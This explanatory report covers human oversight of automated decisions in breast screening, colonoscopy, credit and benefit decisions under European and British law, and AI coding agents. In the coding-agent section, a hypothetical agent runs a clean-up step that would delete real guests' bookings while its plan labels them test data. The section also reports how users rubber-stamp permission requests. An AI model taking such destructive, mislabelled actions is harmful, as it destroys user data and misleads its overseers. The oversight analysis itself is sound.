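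How radiologists use AI may also change over time. In an interim analysis of MASAI, radiologists with AI support detected 20 per cent more cancers, and in the full analysis they detected 29 per cent more. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had got used to the software and perhaps trusted it more, though the increase could also be due to chance. If trust did cause it, trust improved detection, but the result doesn't show what these radiologists would do when the software was wrong.

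The workflow can also affect how radiologists read the images. ScreenTrustCAD and a Hungarian study found only 4 to 5 per cent more cancers with AI. Hernström and colleagues think MASAI's result may have differed because of its software or because its radiologists could use the software's results while they read. They describe the risk scores as a "beneficial bias". A radiologist who knows an image's risk group should be readier to suspect cancer if the risk is high and slower to raise an alarm if it is low. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes the same shift as a possible subconscious effect of sorting cases. The shift is sensible if the score is accurate, but it makes the radiologist more likely to miss a cancer that the software has scored as low risk.

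PRAIM's results are also an argument against having a human look at every image. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the examinations that the software tagged as normal, which were 56.7 per cent of the total. Detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than without AI, close to the 17.6 per cent the study found, and recalls would have fallen by 15 per cent. In the AI group, radiologists had recalled 1,905 women despite a "normal" tag, and 20 of them had cancer.

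Finding those 20 cancers may have mattered enormously to the women who had them, but it also meant recalling 1,885 other women for tests they turned out not to need. A programme could reasonably decide that the radiologists' time is better spent elsewhere. If the software then got worse, the radiologists who read the remaining images would be unlikely to notice, because they would never see the cancers it had cleared. The programme would need another way to check, such as having radiologists read a random sample of cleared images.

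Even clinicians who see every case can fail to notice that a program is often wrong. Sánchez cites a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers did, they found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Doctors saw its alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge its overall accuracy.

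### When the software is wrong

Experiments with deliberate mistakes come closer to testing whether a radiologist can correct the software. In an early and widely cited one, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard set of categories for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists thought that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, in order to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results by experience:

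| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. These percentages are a poor guide to how often radiologists make mistakes in a clinic. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main test were wrong, a far higher share than with software in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The radiologists also saw a suggested rating for the whole examination, which is harder to check than a circle around a spot.

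Newer work partly confirms the finding. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). On scans where the software wrongly reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the software but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Nine readers are too few to establish that experts are unaffected by the software's errors.

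Both experiments tested false or misleading suggestions, but in screening it is more worrying when the software fails to flag a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. The readers' median detection rate for cancers that the software had not flagged was 71 per cent without AI and 39 per cent with it. This study was also small, and the researchers had chosen the cases to include many errors. But it tests the situation that matters most when a workflow has a single reader, because no second person can catch what the first one overlooks.

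It is hard to tell from a changed reading whether a radiologist used her own judgement or deferred to the AI. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiologists in training why they had revised their readings after seeing the AI's results. When they changed the BI-RADS category, some said the software had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others said they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the software. A resident who looks again and finds a tumour has used the software well, but becoming surer of the same answer does not help her catch the software's next mistake.

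Radiologists could also be misled by a human colleague. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. This is a good reason for two readers to work independently, even when both are human. The second-reader and safety-net workflows keep the radiologist's first look independent. In MASAI, the first look was only partly independent, because the radiologist had already seen the AI's score, though not its marks.

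### Reading without the software

All of these arrangements assume that the radiologist can still find a cancer by herself. As she loses this skill, she keeps her formal power to overrule the software but has less reason to use it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can highlight possible growths on the screen during the examination.

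In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software with those done without it in the three months afterwards. Sánchez reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4 per cent of 648 after it.

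The fall is large, but the study does not prove that the doctors lost skill. Patients were not randomly assigned, so those who had a colonoscopy without AI in the second period may have differed from those in the first. The season or some other change at the centres might also have contributed. Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may have paid less attention when it was off rather than forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. Three months is also too short to tell whether the effect lasts.

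*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian study planned in advance to look for such effects. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations in the first phase, 26.7 per cent in the second and 27.2 per cent in the third. Among inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI and fell to 36.3 per cent after its removal, but the first and last phases were about equal once the researchers allowed for differences between patients.

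Pedersen and colleagues therefore found neither learning nor loss of skill. The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because the uncertainty in the Norwegian figures for experienced doctors allows a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, close to the fall in Poland. The data on inexperienced doctors are also limited, since three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Skill loss is a reasonable worry on this evidence, but nobody has yet shown that it happens.

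Colonoscopy may also be a poor guide to mammography. In the Norwegian study the software was active throughout the inspection, so doctors using it never looked first without its help. A radiologist with a safety net reads each image unaided before any warning appears, so she practises the skill every day. It is plausible, but still a guess, that this practice protects her skill. That possibility is a reason to care about the order of the steps even where two workflows find the same number of cancers.

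MASAI's radiologists also kept practising without AI because of the trial's design. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide whether to read for the AI group or the control group, so they worked without the software in about half their sessions. Many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening, according to Lund University. If they use it for every woman, their radiologists will get this practice only if someone schedules sessions without AI. Bainbridge wanted similar practice for plant operators, who would run the process by hand for part of each shift.

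## Decisions about credit, benefits and jobs

Lenders, benefit offices and employers use software to sort people, much as screening programmes use it to sort mammograms, but they have an extra reason to keep a person involved. European data protection law restricts serious decisions made by software alone. An organisation can avoid the restriction by having an employee make the decision, and the easiest way to appear to do this is to have the employee sign whatever the software proposes. Courts and regulators have therefore had to work out how to tell whether the employee actually made the decision.

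### When software decides alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan, a benefit or a job will usually count as significant. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* lists three exceptions: the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented.

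*Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, a page from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains "solely" as "no human involvement" in the decision-making process. Under European guidelines, one click by one employee does not take a decision outside the rule, although a literal reading of that explanation would allow it. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes the guidelines' warning that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement"; oversight of the decision has to be more than a "token gesture".

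Some cases are easy to judge because no person signed off on the decision. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 after complaints from 171 French drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and closed accounts permanently if the ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were suspended. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has since changed its practices. Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* reports that Uber strongly disagrees with the findings and the amount, and has appealed.

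Cases are harder to classify when one organisation's software produces a number and another organisation's employee acts on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with such a case, SCHUFA (C-634/21), in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders scores estimating how likely people are to pay their debts. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked the agency about the score. SCHUFA supplied the score and a general explanation but kept the details of the calculation secret. It argued that it had decided nothing, since the lender had refused the loan.

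The court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when it makes, carries out or ends a contract. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation of the score, because the lender, which takes the decision, often cannot explain it, and the agency, which could, would have no duty to do so.

Under the judgment, what determined a refusal matters more than who signed it. However, the court did not say how much reliance on a score counts as "strong". The German court that referred the case had noted that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases, but a high refusal rate doesn't prove strong reliance. If a lender refuses 97 of 100 people with poor scores, its employee may have relied on the score for each refusal, or may have studied all 100 files and agreed with the score 97 times. Finding out which requires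 looking at how the employee works.

The ruling also led ministers in the Netherlands to doubt whether the tax administration's profiling was lawful. They asked the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, about software that selects tax returns and benefit claims for closer inspection. It replied in October 2024 with *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). According to a summary of the advice in a parliamentary answer published by the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2025), officials need no specific law for such software if they use its selections only to decide whether to make enquiries or gather information. Any consequences for the person must follow from manual handling with meaningful human intervention, and further conditions apply.

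This is a sensible place to put the human, but it assumes that being selected does little harm. The same authority acknowledged in its consultation draft that further investigation "could significantly impact the data subject". A family that has to prove its income again every few months because the software keeps selecting it has a reason to complain, even if an official eventually approves every payment.

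### The British test

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the European Union but has since replaced it. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Most of the Act's data protection reforms took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

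The Act does not define "meaningful", but the regulator's March 2026 draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives five criteria. They are easier to understand alongside examples of how a loan officer could fail to meet them.

| What the person should do or have | How a loan officer could fail |
|---|---|
| Review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome | The applicant has already received the refusal |
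| Be able to influence the outcome | The program stores the officer's comments but refuses the loan anyway |
| Have the discretion and authority to alter the decision | Only a manager can approve a loan against the score, and the manager never does |
| Have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | The officer does not know that the score is unreliable for self-employed people |
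| Take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision | The officer sees the score but not the income figures |

The list is not exhaustive. The ICO wants the person to apply it to every decision, so checking a sample is not enough, because nobody has been meaningfully involved in the decisions outside it. Typing in the data does not count as involvement, and neither does designing the system, since designers finish their work before anyone applies. The organisation should also keep a record of how the person took part.

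None of the five criteria mentions the reviewer's workload. An officer with 90 seconds for each file could meet the first four and appear to meet the last, because the income figures are on the screen even if the officer has no time to read them. The regulator could reply that an officer who doesn't read the figures hasn't taken them into account. That is a fair reading, but an employer would notice the problem more easily if the compliance form had a line for minutes per case.

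One of the regulator's examples of meaningful involvement is also rather generous. An automated clocking-in system flags that an employee has been late a certain number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. But the example mentions only a review of "that data", meaning the clocking-in records, and a manager who looks at nothing else can confirm that the employee was late without finding out why.

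The ICO's guidance on automated decisions is not settled. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq reported that a final version was due that summer, but in late November Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* still described the guidance as forthcoming. It will feed into a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account in relevant cases and which is unlikely to take effect before 2027. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that, after a review of recruitment, the regulator concluded that many employers probably rely on solely automated decisions.

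Failing the test now has milder consequences in Britain than in the European Union. A British lender can automate a significant decision without meeting one of the three European exceptions, unless the decision uses especially sensitive data, such as health data, or relies on a legal basis called recognised legitimate interest. The lender must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A lender may therefore do better to admit that software decides, and to spend money on people who handle complaints rather than on a sham review.

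Two features of the new law could weaken the test. Ministers may, with Parliament's approval, make regulations stating that particular kinds of case do or do not involve a person meaningfully, so a future government could declare a quick sign-off sufficient. The Act also sets a looser standard for the intelligence services, whose decisions do not count as "entirely automated" if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision", even if nobody ever uses that opportunity.

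### What the Dutch regulator adds

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, published its final guidance in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* summarises it as a framework with four parts, which the consultation draft names as the human, technology and design, process, and governance. Much of the Dutch draft covers the conditions around the reviewer, such as the order in which the screen presents data, the routine of the job, workload, support and training, whereas the British draft lists what a reviewer must be able to do. The Dutch authority says its questions are not a checklist, since not all of them will apply to every process.

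The two regulators differ most clearly on what evidence the person reviewing a decision needs. The Dutch draft also uses an example about lateness, in which an algorithm flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in later than colleagues. The human assessor notices that the employee had a dentist appointment that day. The Dutch regulator thinks assessors should be able to look beyond the algorithm's data. Otherwise, the assessment may not be meaningful and the decision may still count as solely automated. The HR manager in the British example would therefore need access to a calendar, or at least permission to ask the employee.

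Other examples concern errors and gaps in the data. An algorithm may treat an unusually large sum as a sign of fraud when someone has put a comma in the wrong place. It may also draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field if the person's address is protected. An assessor who recognises these cases can correct them if the system accepts corrections. The draft asks designers to decide whether assessors may disregard, add to or correct the data.

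The authority doesn't assume that more human input is always better. Assessors' biases may be a reason for using an algorithm, and a request for more information can be a burden. It also points out that a human judgement can seem less convincing than a number. If an interviewer thinks a candidate lacks leadership, but software has rated the candidate's leadership 9 on the basis of a cover letter, the interviewer may accept the score just because "9" is easier to defend than an impression. Employers who want independent judgements could ask for the interviewer's view before showing the score, which is also how the safety net in German mammography works.

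Incentives can spoil an otherwise well-designed review. In another Dutch example, a company that assesses claims for insurers tells both the algorithm's designers and the human assessors not to decide in favour of policyholders too often. The assessors may have enough training, information and formal authority to meet the British criteria, but they would still know which outcome their employer prefers.

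To check whether human intervention works, the Dutch draft suggests counting how often assessors reject the algorithm's outcome and planting errors to see whether they notice, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025). Planting errors is the better check, because a low rejection rate can mean either a careless assessor or a good algorithm. The draft also warns organisations against shifting responsibility onto the assessor.

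### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act classifies certain AI systems as high-risk, including those that evaluate people's creditworthiness, filter job applications, or help authorities decide who is eligible for benefits. The credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Article 14 requires the companies that develop high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

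As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable overseers to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely, with a stop button or a similar procedure

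Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A bank therefore cannot rely on the developer's override button if its loan officers are not allowed to press it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in that year's Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for credit, hiring and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody explains exactly how to provide the required person or how to enforce the rule. That is somewhat unfair, because the text is fairly specific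 about what overseers must be able to do, though vague about how well they must do it. The provision on awareness of automation bias is an example, since earlier research found that the bias persists even in people who have been warned about it.

### Whether the two articles require different people

Baum and Laux argue that the two laws call for different kinds of human involvement. Article 22 is naturally read as requiring a gate, while Article 14 requires "effective" oversight, which they take to mean a switch. A rubber stamp satisfies the wording of Article 22 but not that of Article 14. They conclude that a well-designed switch under Article 14 may protect people better than the gate Article 22 seems to require.

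They say this is an account of what oversight should mean, not an explanation of the AI Act's own terms. The Act's text does not fit the division neatly. Article 14 warns about automation bias particularly in systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, and those people are often gates, like a loan officer whose approval the bank needs. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 generally also forbids the user to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, which clearly makes those people gates.

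Baum and Laux can answer the first point, since they allow one person to be both a gate and an overseer. The two confirmations are harder to fit into their account, because the law itself makes this gate part of human oversight.

Their reading of Article 22 also matches its wording better than its application. European regulators have long refused to accept token human involvement, and the British version has put the word "meaningful" into the statute. A reviewer who meets the five British criteria has much of the knowledge and authority that Article 14 requires of an overseer.

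Overseeing a system still differs from deciding individual cases, as when a bank checks only a sample. Suppose a team reads 200 of last month's 10,000 automated refusals, discovers that the software undervalues part-time income, and has it corrected. This is useful oversight of the system. Under the British guidance, however, the other 9,800 refusals are still not human decisions, because no one looked at them before they went out. Conversely, a bank could have an officer carefully decide each of the 10,000 cases and still have nobody in a position to notice the pattern.

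Whether a switch protects people better than a gate depends on the kind of mistake. If an applicant misplaces a comma on the form, someone needs to read that form before the refusal goes out. Finding a mistake that affects part-time workers as a group requires someone to compare thousands of results.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

The laws assume that people with the right powers will correct the software often enough to matter, but an early experiment gave reason to doubt this. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen had online participants use a risk score to help them make predictions about loan applicants and defendants awaiting trial. The participants could not judge the score's accuracy or their own. They did not rely on the score less when it performed badly, and they showed bias in how they used it. Baum and Laux cite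 the experiment as evidence that scores can make people's decisions worse or less fair even when the decision formally requires a person. But the participants were not judges or loan officers, and their predictions did not affect real defendants or applicants.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports more encouraging results from real decisions at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool gives them a risk score, and a technical fault made some of the scores they saw wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. Green later acknowledged this study in his critique of oversight policies.

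The hotline staff may have done better because they had other evidence to compare the score with. Someone who has just heard a caller describe a child's injuries has good reason to question a low score. Green and Chen's participants had only a short profile and the score. If this explains the difference, giving people their own evidence helps more than reminding them to be sceptical. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the studies also differed in the people, the task and the stakes.

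In an experiment published in 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight in hiring and lending, the two settings of greatest legal concern. Professionals in human resources and banking made decisions with the help of AI recommendations. Some received recommendations from a system that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers saw a need for guidance on when to override a recommendation.

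This is compatible with the hotline study, because a wrong score for one family may clash with what the caller said, whereas discrimination rarely shows in a single file. If software takes a few points off every foreign applicant, each recommendation can look reasonable by itself. Even a careful loan officer would struggle to find the fault without comparing many similar applicants of different nationalities, so a bank that relies on individual review to prevent discrimination is relying on people who can't see it. The interviews also support the Dutch regulator's concern about incentives, because more training would not help an officer who notices unfairness but believes the employer prefers the safer borrower.

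### One refused loan

An invented case shows how the tests work. Marta, a self-employed translator, asks a lender for €8,000. The lender's own software gives her a score of 43 and recommends refusing anyone below 50. The software counted two months without income as a loss of work, but her bank statements show that a client paid three invoices late, all in the third month. Ruben, a loan officer, confirms the recommendation, and the lender refuses her the loan.

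Suppose first that Ruben may approve loans of up to €10,000 himself, has ten minutes for the file, can open the statements, and may telephone Marta. He has overridden 70 of the last 2,000 recommended refusals and written down his reasons each time. He notices the late payments but decides that someone who depends so heavily on one client is too great a risk. The decision is his under both the European and the British rules, even if another officer would have approved the loan, because the tests establish only whether a person made the decision.

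The table changes one fact at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| What changes | Did a person decide Marta's case? | Can Ruben oversee the software? |
|---|---|---|
| A manager must agree to every override and never does | Probably not | Not effectively, because he lacks authority |
| He has one minute for each file | Probably not, if he needs longer to read the statements | Only for faults that he can spot at a glance |
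| He sees the score and a summary, but no statements, and may not contact Marta | Probably not | Partly, if he sees results across many cases and can report faults |
| He has never overridden a refusal | Unclear until someone tests his work | Unclear for the same reason |
| The refusal goes out at once, and he looks at it only if Marta complains | No | Possibly, if he can correct the system afterwards |

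Authority gives the clearest result. If Ruben needs permission to change a decision and his managers never give it, he can't change the decision, however well he understands it. Needing approval doesn't in itself prevent overrides, since hotline staff in Allegheny County needed it for some overrides and still made them. The lender's records should show whether managers ever approve a change.

Whether Ruben had enough time is more open to dispute. Under the British draft, Marta's lawyer would have to argue that he could not have taken the statements into account in one minute, while the Dutch draft addresses workload directly. The lender might answer that most files are simple and that Ruben can spend longer on difficult ones. That would be a good answer if the software marked Marta's file as difficult, or if Ruben could tell from the first screen that something was odd. If he sees only "income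 interrupted" in the summary, he has no reason to slow down.

Access to evidence matters most in this case, because Ruben can't see the software's mistake without the statements. Even with an hour and full authority, he could refuse Marta for a reason that isn't true. The Dutch draft deals with this better than the British one, whose last criterion covers only the data and factors "on which the decision was based". A lender could claim to have met that criterion by showing Ruben the software's misleading summary.

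The record of overrides is evidence about Ruben's work, not one of his powers. If he has accepted all 2,000 recommended refusals, the software may be excellent, or he may never look at the cases. The lender could ask a second officer to decide 100 of those cases without seeing the score. If the second officer would have approved four of them for good reasons, Ruben has probably let about 80 mistaken refusals through. If the second officer agrees with all 100 refusals, Ruben's record looks much less suspicious. The 70 overrides in the first version need a similar check, because he could have overridden the wrong cases.

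The record would also matter if the score came from an outside agency. A lender that never departs from the score appears to draw strongly on it, so under the SCHUFA ruling the agency may itself have made an automated decision about Marta and owe her an explanation. Seventy overrides with reasons given would help the agency argue that the lender decides for itself.

If no person decided, the result for Marta depends on where she lives. In the Netherlands the refusal is unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies. In Britain it may well be lawful, but the lender has to tell her about the automated decision and let her contest it and ask for a person to intervene. She could then send the statements and explain the late invoices. Whoever handles her complaint will need time to read the statements and the authority to approve the loan. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says its advice is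 also relevant to this later intervention.

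## Software work done by AI agents

A loan officer such as Ruben makes one decision about each file, but a programmer who gives a task to an AI agent may have to make dozens, most of them about small steps whose importance depends on what comes next. Many programmers now let the agent take those steps without asking.

Suppose Nadia works for a hotel-booking company, and guests with an apostrophe in their names, such as O'Brien, can't open their bookings on its website. She describes the problem to a coding agent, a language model connected to tools that let it read files, change them and run commands on her computer. The agent searches the code, proposes a plan, edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. When the tests pass, it bundles its changes into a pull request, which is a proposal to add them to the company's shared code. A colleague may review the pull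 request before someone merges the changes into that code.

The fault has also created duplicate bookings, so the agent's plan includes the step "clean up duplicate test bookings". A settings file on Nadia's computer points to the live database instead of the test copy, so the clean-up command would delete real guests' bookings. Nadia can act at several points.

| Point of control | What Nadia sees | What she can still prevent |
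|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | Her own instructions | Any work on the bookings, if she asks for a change to the code alone and the agent complies |
| Limiting permissions | The files, commands and accounts the agent may use | The deletion, even if she isn't watching, provided the agent has no access to the live database |
| Approving the plan | A list of intended steps | The clean-up step, though the plan calls the bookings test data |
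| Approving single actions | The command, perhaps with the agent's explanation | The deletion, if she notices that the command will run on the live database |
| Interrupting | The steps as they happen | Later steps, but not a deletion that has already run |
| Reviewing the result | The changed code and the test results | A faulty change to the website, but not the deletion, which the pull request doesn't show |
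| Undoing | The damage, perhaps after a guest complains | Permanent loss, if the company has a recent backup |

A company that relies on reviewing pull requests therefore checks the code an agent wrote but not everything the agent did while writing it. Limiting permissions, a form of anticipatory correction, is the only one of these controls that works while Nadia is at lunch. But Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes a sandbox (an isolated area where the agent can do little harm) as safe but laborious in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, because someone has to configure each new capability.

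### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by the role they leave to the user. It treats autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

| Role | How the work proceeds | Controls the user must have | Gate or switch |
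|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans, and the agent helps on request | Planning, and a request or approval before each action | Gate |
| Collaborator | Both plan and carry out parts of the work | A shared view of progress, and the ability to take over and hand back | A switch over the agent's share |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | A way to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no | A gate where the agent waits for an answer, otherwise a switch |
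| Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential | Approval of consequential actions, and a say in which actions need it | A gate for those actions only |
| Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can read its logs | An emergency off switch | A switch that can only stop everything |

These roles describe control better than "in" and "on" the loop do. Nadia could be called "on the loop" as a collaborator, a consultant or an observer, but what she could do about the clean-up would be very different in each role. As a collaborator, she could delete that step and keep the repair. As a consultant, she could pause the agent and ask it to change the plan, but might have no way to edit the plan herself. As an observer, she would have to shut the agent down and lose the unfinished repair.

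The term "in the loop" also doesn't distinguish an operator, who decides what to do next, from an approver, who answers a question the agent has framed. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an agent whose user is an approver picks a format for a report and asks the user to confirm it, while an agent whose user is a consultant might ask what the user wants from the report.

But the roles describe an agent better than they describe a working day, because one person can move between several roles. Nadia may edit the plan as a collaborator, approve two commands, and then watch the rest as an observer. The colleague who reviews her pull request has no role in the scheme, because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. That user may also be another AI agent, so saying that an agent has an approver doesn't establish that a person is involved.

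The role names can also mislead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists the five roles, which describe the user, alongside an older scale on which "consultant" and "collaborator" describe the AI. A "level 3 collaborator" on the older scale is therefore software, while a "level 2 collaborator" among the five roles is the person using it. This confusion matters more as organisations adopt the roles. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) already uses them to sort companies' internal agents by risk, with stricter governance at the higher levels.

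*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes a more detailed specification. For each human step, a company would state when it occurs, who takes part, what they may do and through which channel the request reaches them. A request to delete live bookings could then go to the database administrator, who is more likely than Nadia to recognise the danger. The paper doesn't report a trial of the design, but stating who takes part is a useful addition because the five roles don't specify whether an approver knows anything about databases.

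### Approvals and interruptions

Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file, unless the user chose otherwise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users let the agent run without any manual approval more often, but also interrupted it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run this way in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. Users with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with about 9 per cent for more experienced users.

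Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching for trouble. In terms of gates and switches, people give up a gate and use their switch more. They don't necessarily lose control, because someone who no longer has to approve a hundred harmless commands may have more attention left for one that matters. The agent can also stop to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it.

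The figures are also compatible with a loss of control. Only 32 per cent of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, while 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more interruptions, and people who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start. The study also doesn't count the mistakes that nobody interrupted. Users can interrupt an agent only if they are watching it. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1 per cent lasted more than 45 minutes, and a command that deletes bookings may take less than a second.

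Later evidence from the same company suggests that the approvals people gave up weren't protecting them much. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of requests for permission to act. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone proves little. The company therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers refused it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, and testers refused only six of those it missed.

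The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have assumed that nothing could go wrong, so programmers who could lose real data might do better. But that assumption explains less well why testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic sells the product and designed the study, so an outside replication would be valuable, but the result points in the same direction as the findings of Bainbridge and others about monitoring.

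People seem to pay more attention to plans, since the company's users reject 39 per cent of those they see. Some of these rejections must reflect taste. Still, Nadia can judge a plan against her own purpose far more easily than she can judge the tenth file command in a row.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check, called auto mode, the default on its individual and team plans. It allows or blocks each action, and screens especially for those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions manually again. Software therefore decides whether most actions go ahead, though the user can turn auto mode off. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

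Auto mode may well be safer than manual approval. Among sessions that the company's safety systems flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Cheng and Cheng suggest that repeated human approval of similar actions may indicate that an organisation can safely automate them. The experiment with the testers suggests this is a poor rule, because a record of Nadia approving every such action would be as ambiguous as a record of Ruben never overriding a refusal.

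### What merge and revert rates miss

Faster agents also create work for the people who review the results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that gave its programmers AI coding tools without spending limits. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

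The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers produced an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. He et al. attribute only part of this increase to AI use itself, which they estimate raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. They are more confident that AI use raised output than they are about the size of the effect, because developers chose when to start using the tools. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so splitting the same work into smaller pieces doesn't explain the rise in pull requests.

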